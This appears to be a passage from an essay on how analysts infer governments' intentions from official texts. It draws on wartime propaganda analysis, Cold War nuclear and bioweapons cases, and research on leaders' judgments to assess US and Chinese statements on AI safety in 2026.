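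Researchers could get closer to intent by recording, for each mention of a danger, whether the text gives somebody a duty, names the body responsible, sets a deadline and provides a penalty. Coders would probably agree on the answers, which are also harder for a government to fake. China's phrase about keeping AI under human control would so far score zero for enforceable duties. If the phrase became no more common next year but a regulator gained the power to stop a dangerous model, this measure would show a change that counting the phrase would miss.

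## How often have readers of official texts been right, and what errors do they make?

Coders can agree on how to classify every sentence of a government's texts on AI and still misjudge its plans, and the records that would show the mistake are secret. For a few older cases, historians can check what readers concluded at the time against captured files, open archives or the testimony of retired officials.

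### Nazi propaganda and the captured files

In 1941 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting, set up a service to monitor foreign radio, later known as the Foreign Broadcast Information Service (FBIS). Its first analytic report came out on 6 December 1941. According to Mercado's *FBIS Against the Axis, 1941-1945*, the analysts noted that Radio Tokyo had become more hostile and was no longer appealing for peace, as it had in earlier periods of tension. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor the next day. The analysts had judged the mood correctly but had not named a target.

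FBIS analysts began by counting and classifying what they heard, but soon found that they could draw inferences without counting. *Research and Propaganda Analysis Methodology* (1988), an internal FBIS memo, describes their method. An analyst used the content of a broadcast to infer what the propagandists wanted to achieve, and then what their leaders must have known, expected or planned to have that aim. Harold Graves, a senior FBIS official, explained the reasoning to Congress in 1944 with the example of a boy who has been in a fight. Asked who won, the boy answers that his opponent didn't fight fair, so his parents know that he lost. Similarly, German stories about enemy atrocities could indicate that the war was going badly for Germany. The parents can infer this because they know how boys talk, and an analyst needs a long record of German broadcasts to make similar inferences.

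Alexander George, one of the wartime analysts, tested the method in his book *Propaganda Analysis* (1959). He compared the analysts' inferences with captured German documents, especially the diaries of the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, and concluded that 81 per cent had been accurate. George (1956), in *Prediction of Political Action by Means of Propaganda Analysis*, had already set out the evidence on several cases:

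| Subject | What analysts inferred | What later records show |
|---|---|---|
| Russian front, 1943 | Germany would not attack on the scale of the previous two summers | Hitler ordered a limited offensive, at Kursk. In late May, Washington still expected a "monstrous" one |
| Captured Allied airmen, 1943 | Germany would not follow Japan in putting them on trial | Goebbels wrote on 10 May that Hitler had no intention of doing so |
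| Brazil, 1942 | A change in German broadcasts pointed to action against the country | Hitler approved a submarine attack in May, and submarines torpedoed five ships on 15 August. No document ties the broadcasts to the plan |
| Secret weapons, 1943 | Germany's promised weapon of retaliation was real but had met a delay | Goebbels noted in September that Allied bombing had set it back by four to eight weeks |

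The CIA's review *Propaganda Analysis, by Alexander L. George* reports that British analysts did better than the Americans on Germany's secret weapons. The British assumed that Goebbels wouldn't deliberately mislead his own public about German strength, and that he would promise retaliation no more than about three months before he could deliver it. From these assumptions they worked out when German leaders expected to use the weapon. Even a perfect reading of Goebbels could reveal only what he expected, and he was wrong about the date. The first flying bombs fell on London in June 1944, later than German leaders had hoped.

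The Americans also failed over North Africa, where the Allies landed in November 1942. Nobody had briefed them to look for signs of German concern about the region, so they kept searching the broadcasts for German views on a landing across the English Channel or in northern Europe.

The method is weakest when leaders decide not to prepare the public for what they are about to do. A government has reason to prepare its people for something that will shock them, such as an unexpected declaration of war. It has less reason to announce a welcome surprise, and a strong reason to keep quiet about an offensive that may fail. George recognised that leaders could skip the preparation, which might leave analysts with no statements to interpret.

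If an analyst answered yes-or-no questions with 81 per cent accuracy, and was as good at spotting a yes as a no, each answer would have a likelihood ratio of 0.81/0.19, or 4.3. A yes would then raise a probability of 40 per cent to 74 per cent. But the 81 per cent figure covers only inferences that George could check, and accuracy across all inferences could have been lower. Suppose, with invented numbers, that George could check 60 of 100 inferences and that half of the other 40 were right. Overall accuracy would then be about 69 per cent. Some of the questions may also have been easy, since a reader who always predicts that nothing will change is often right. When the FBIS memo appeared in 1988, nobody had published a comparable study of analysts who covered other countries.

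### The warning of October 1950

China gave both public and private warnings before it entered the Korean War. On 30 September 1950, as American and South Korean forces approached the 38th parallel, the border with North Korea, Premier Zhou Enlai said in a speech that China would not stand aside if imperialists invaded its neighbour. In the early hours of 3 October he summoned the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar, and told him that China would intervene if American troops crossed the parallel. India passed the message to Washington because Washington and Beijing had no diplomatic relations.

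American leaders treated Zhou's warning as a bluff. They distrusted Panikkar, whom they considered sympathetic to the Chinese Communists, and suspected that Zhou was trying to influence an imminent United Nations vote on Korea. American troops crossed the 38th parallel within days. Chinese troops began entering Korea in large numbers on 19 October.

Their suspicions were reasonable, because a bluffing government could have sent the same message through the same ambassador. But they mistakenly treated a motive for bluffing as proof of a bluff. The decision to intervene was also less settled than it seems in hindsight. Chinese leaders were still arguing about it when Zhou spoke, and they hesitated again after Stalin held back air support. A reader who took the warning at face value would have been right about the outcome but would have overestimated how firm the decision was.

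Once Chinese troops had entered the Korean War, China's domestic propaganda proved more useful than other intelligence. Terrazas (2021) recounts in *Propanal*, a US Army master's thesis, that on 1 November FBIS inferred from an unusual propaganda campaign that at least 100,000 Chinese soldiers had entered the war. Other agencies reported 18,000 "volunteers". The campaign probably revealed the scale of the intervention because Chinese leaders needed public support for a large war and couldn't seek it nationwide without foreigners noticing.

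The CIA's Office of Current Intelligence thought analysts should draw conclusions only about the direction of the propaganda itself, and called anything further "dangerous". Terrazas also reports an internal claim that propaganda analysis would have predicted Yugoslavia's break with the Soviet bloc up to several weeks ahead. This is poor support for the method because the assessors made the claim after the break, when they knew which broadcasts to look at.

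### What Soviet planners had in mind

As the Soviet Union collapsed, American researchers under John Hines interviewed former Soviet generals, military analysts and weapons designers about the nuclear strategy of 1965 to 1985. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995) compares their testimony with declassified American intelligence estimates and with interviews of American officials. The contractor BDM produced a related two-volume study for the Pentagon.

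The BDM team concluded that American analysts had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how far fear of nuclear war restrained Soviet leaders. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) recounts a general's memory of a 1972 exercise in which briefers told Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens. When they asked him to press a button, he trembled and asked whether it was really only an exercise.

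Official texts had contributed to the misjudgement. In the late 1970s the historian Richard Pipes argued, largely from Soviet military writing, that the Soviet Union did not regard nuclear war as mutual suicide and thought the better-prepared side could win. Soviet ideology did hold that the country could survive such a war. But according to the interviews, nobody in the leadership believed it, and a Defence Ministry study had found in 1968 that Moscow could not win even by striking first. Pipes understood the doctrine but wrongly assumed that the leaders believed it.

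American analysts may also have misread Soviet conduct. They saw the growing number of missiles as a sign of aggressive plans, but the BDM team attributed much of the growth to the defence industry. Design bureaus competed to build missiles for the same missions, and industry officials resisted cuts because of the unemployment they would cause. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not entirely persuaded that industrialists had so much influence.

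Soviet officers made a similar mistake about the United States. Satellite photographs showed them that American missile silos had little overhead protection and stood close together. They concluded that such vulnerable weapons must be meant for a first strike, and almost all the interviewees said they had thought the United States was preparing for one. A silo is much harder to fake than a speech, but observers can still misread it if they are wrong about why it was built.

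The interviews also have limits. The BDM team acknowledged that memories fade and people recall selectively, and officers of a defeated state have an obvious reason to describe its plans as defensive. Their testimony is more convincing when it embarrasses them, as in their account of a Defence Council that rubber-stamped whatever the missile builders wanted.

### Two Soviet promises

In June 1982 the Soviet Union pledged at the United Nations not to use nuclear weapons first. Many Western officials dismissed the pledge as propaganda. After German reunification, researchers obtained East German records of exercises by the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, and some took them as proof that the alliance had planned to strike first.

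The BDM team thought that these researchers had confused a first strike with pre-emption. In the exercises, Soviet and allied forces fired because they had seen NATO preparing to fire. Former officials said that the Soviet Union had followed a no-first-use policy since the mid-1970s and that Brezhnev had renounced pre-emption in 1980. By their account, there were several years when a planner could have considered himself bound by no first use while preparing to launch before NATO did. He would have seen himself as the defender even though his missiles would have landed first. The pledge probably expressed a sincere wish to avoid starting a nuclear war, but it was a less reliable guide to what Soviet forces would have done in a crisis if they had believed an attack was coming.

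The other promise was a treaty. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and was one of the three governments formally entrusted with its text. Soon afterwards it expanded its secret programme to make such weapons, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug developer. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

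Someone who judged the two promises by their legal form would have been wrong to trust the treaty more. It was binding but included no inspections, so a government that meant to cheat could still sign it. The cover-up also shows that a lack of reported violations proves little when nobody has the right to inspect.

The programme's staff misread the United States in turn. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues did not believe he had, and assumed the Americans had only hidden their work better.

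### What leaders and intelligence agencies look at

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, examines what governments normally use to judge a rival's intentions. It draws on interviews and more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. It covers British assessments of Nazi Germany before the Second World War and American assessments of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term.

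Yarhi-Milo tested three explanations of how observers judge a rival's intentions. If they mainly watch behaviour, an act that requires sacrifice, such as withdrawing troops from a foreign war, should change their minds. If they mainly watch capabilities, a large change in the rival's weapons should do so. Her own "selective attention" thesis predicts that leaders will rely on their existing theories and vivid personal impressions, while intelligence agencies will rely on the military inventories they have spent years learning to count.

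The records strongly supported selective attention and gave mixed support to the other two explanations. Leaders relied heavily on face-to-face meetings and often ignored their own experts, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* with Yarhi-Milo. Those who already distrusted an adversary could dismiss even a concession that required real sacrifice as a trick or a response to economic trouble. Someone who strictly followed Bayes' rule would become at least slightly less suspicious after such a concession, but Yarhi-Milo allows that some leaders don't change their minds at all.

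She deliberately did not ask whether the observers were right. In the best-known cases, Neville Chamberlain left his first meeting with Hitler in 1938 believing that Hitler would keep his word, while Reagan's growing trust in Mikhail Gorbachev turned out much better. A meeting can therefore change a leader's mind without making the leader more accurate. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. If Trump resembles the leaders in her study, his impressions of Xi will influence him more than anything in TC260's framework.

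### Four recurring errors

Readers often assume that the other side thinks as they do, an error that intelligence analysts call mirror-imaging. The Soviet biologists made it when they assumed that Americans were cheating too. Kyle Chan (2026) argues in *China is scared of AI* that American AI safety experts wrongly expect Chinese officials to share their fears. In his account, Chinese policymakers worry more about deepfakes of leaders, psychological dependence on chatbots and political unrest, and seem to think that runaway self-improvement is a long way off. This correction can go too far, because assuming that a foreign government must think differently is also a guess. TC260's warning about self-improving AI came out in the same week as Chan's article.

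Another error is to interpret each text to fit an existing belief. Americans who expected a bluff in 1950 found reasons to dismiss Zhou's warning as a bluff. This error is hardest to notice when any evidence can be made to fit the belief. Readers can check for it by asking what the government could have said that would have counted against the belief.

Outsiders also mistake one body for the whole state, as they did with the Soviet missile factories and the Global Times editorial on Taiwan.

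Finally, readers treat silence as consent, or as proof that nothing is happening. During the Second World War, American monitors listened for signs that Germany expected the Allied landings in Italy and heard none. Resistance was light, so Germany probably didn't expect them, but a careful enemy planning an ambush would also have stayed silent. Readers make a similar mistake if they take the Chinese foreign ministry's polite reply about "super intelligence" as agreement to the term.

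### Mutual suspicion in 2026

Commentators in China and the United States made several of these errors about each other's safety proposals. In September, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown, and Global Times' *Targeting China's AI* described it as a "Cold War playbook". The newspaper cited the chip restrictions and his proposals to stop Chinese companies from copying American models and to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

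This reading had a real basis, but Amodei also wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", as ABC News reported. Someone who feared both uncontrolled AI and a Chinese lead could have written every line of the essay. The restrictions are therefore good evidence that Amodei wanted to keep the American lead, but hardly any evidence that he feigned his fear of AI.

Other Chinese commentators adopted a theory that no American statement could have disproved. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a Global Times article, quoted experts who said that American supporters and opponents of a slowdown shared the aim of containing China. The opponents included Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, who said that the United States would lose its edge under a moratorium. If both support and opposition are taken to show a wish to contain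 China, neither is evidence of it. The experts also treated a company, a legislature and a finance ministry as a single author.

Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) used a better method, comparing what the American companies said with what they did. It found them expanding their computing power, building new models and preparing to sell shares while their leaders called for restraint. This conduct weakens their case, but a company may sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to slow down alone, because its rivals would overtake it. The test of its sincerity would be whether it slowed down once its rivals had agreed to.

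American readings of Chinese proposals were sometimes milder. China launched its World AI Cooperation Organization in July with 29 founding members. In *Who should regulate global AI?*, Ruwitch (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR that China was seeking influence abroad and bigger markets for its models. Samm Sacks, then a fellow at the think tank New America, called the launch "a propaganda win" but blamed the United States for leaving a void. Trump's view that China wanted to stop American progress was closer to the Chinese commentators' view of Amodei.

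Each side was right that the other's proposal served the proposer's interests. But governments rarely propose anything that would harm their own position, whether or not they are sincere, so the fact that a proposal benefits its proposer is weak evidence of bad faith.

At least one suspicious reader made predictions that can be checked. In July, Asia Times (2026) quoted the Chinese columnist Chen Xia as saying that the September talks would produce only toothless clauses on managing risk and no American concession on export controls. Chen considered the American approach a tactic ahead of the early November elections and expected containment to become more obvious afterwards. As Chen had expected, the summit set no limits and tighter chip rules followed in November. But Trump met Xi again after the elections, which counts against the theory that Washington wanted talks only for electoral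 gain.

### How far the old cases apply to AI

Readers of official statements on AI will probably be right less often than George's success rate suggests. Goebbels supervised German propaganda closely, so a change of tone was often deliberate. China's official media still resemble that system in some respects, though Chinese ministries and newspapers don't always coordinate. American statements on AI come from officials and companies that argue in public, so a change of tone may mean only that a different person was speaking.

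Private companies also hold much of the AI capability. In 1950, Chinese leaders could order their army into Korea, but a US president who promises to warn Beijing about a dangerous American model depends on a company to notice the danger and report it. The Soviet missile builders are a partial precedent, because they influenced the arsenal more than outsiders realised, but they belonged to the state and couldn't sell their products around the world. Anyone predicting American conduct on AI has to read statements from both the companies and the government, and judge which can overrule the other.

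Governments usually have to prepare their public for war, and analysts drew much of their evidence from that preparation. Training a powerful AI model requires no such preparation. The closest historical parallel may therefore be the Soviet biological weapons programme, in which a fairly small number of specialists worked behind a civilian front on technology with peaceful uses. Large data centres are easier to spot than fermenters because they use so much electricity, but a satellite can't show what the chips inside are computing.

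The record of past statements on AI is also much thinner. When China issued its 496th "serious warning" about American aircraft in 1971, an analyst could see that nothing had followed the previous 495. By contrast, when Chinese warnings to Vietnam in December 1978 included threats that had not appeared since the 1962 war with India, FBIS had reason to expect an attack. Analysts of AI have only a few years of texts and no AI crisis between major powers whose outcome they know, so if Beijing hardened its language about loss of control, they could not check what had followed similar changes in the past.

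Changes in technology also change what the texts mean. A 1982 pledge about nuclear missiles concerned weapons that planners had understood for decades. A government that promises human control of AI may face systems a year later that its drafters hadn't imagined, and it may not yet have decided what to do about them. If it hasn't decided, even a complete set of its secret files would contain no intention to discover.

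The fast pace does let readers check their predictions sooner. George had to wait for a war to end, and Hines for a state to collapse. AI analysts can record what they expect from the next summit, standard or chip rule, with a probability and a date, and often learn within months whether they were right.
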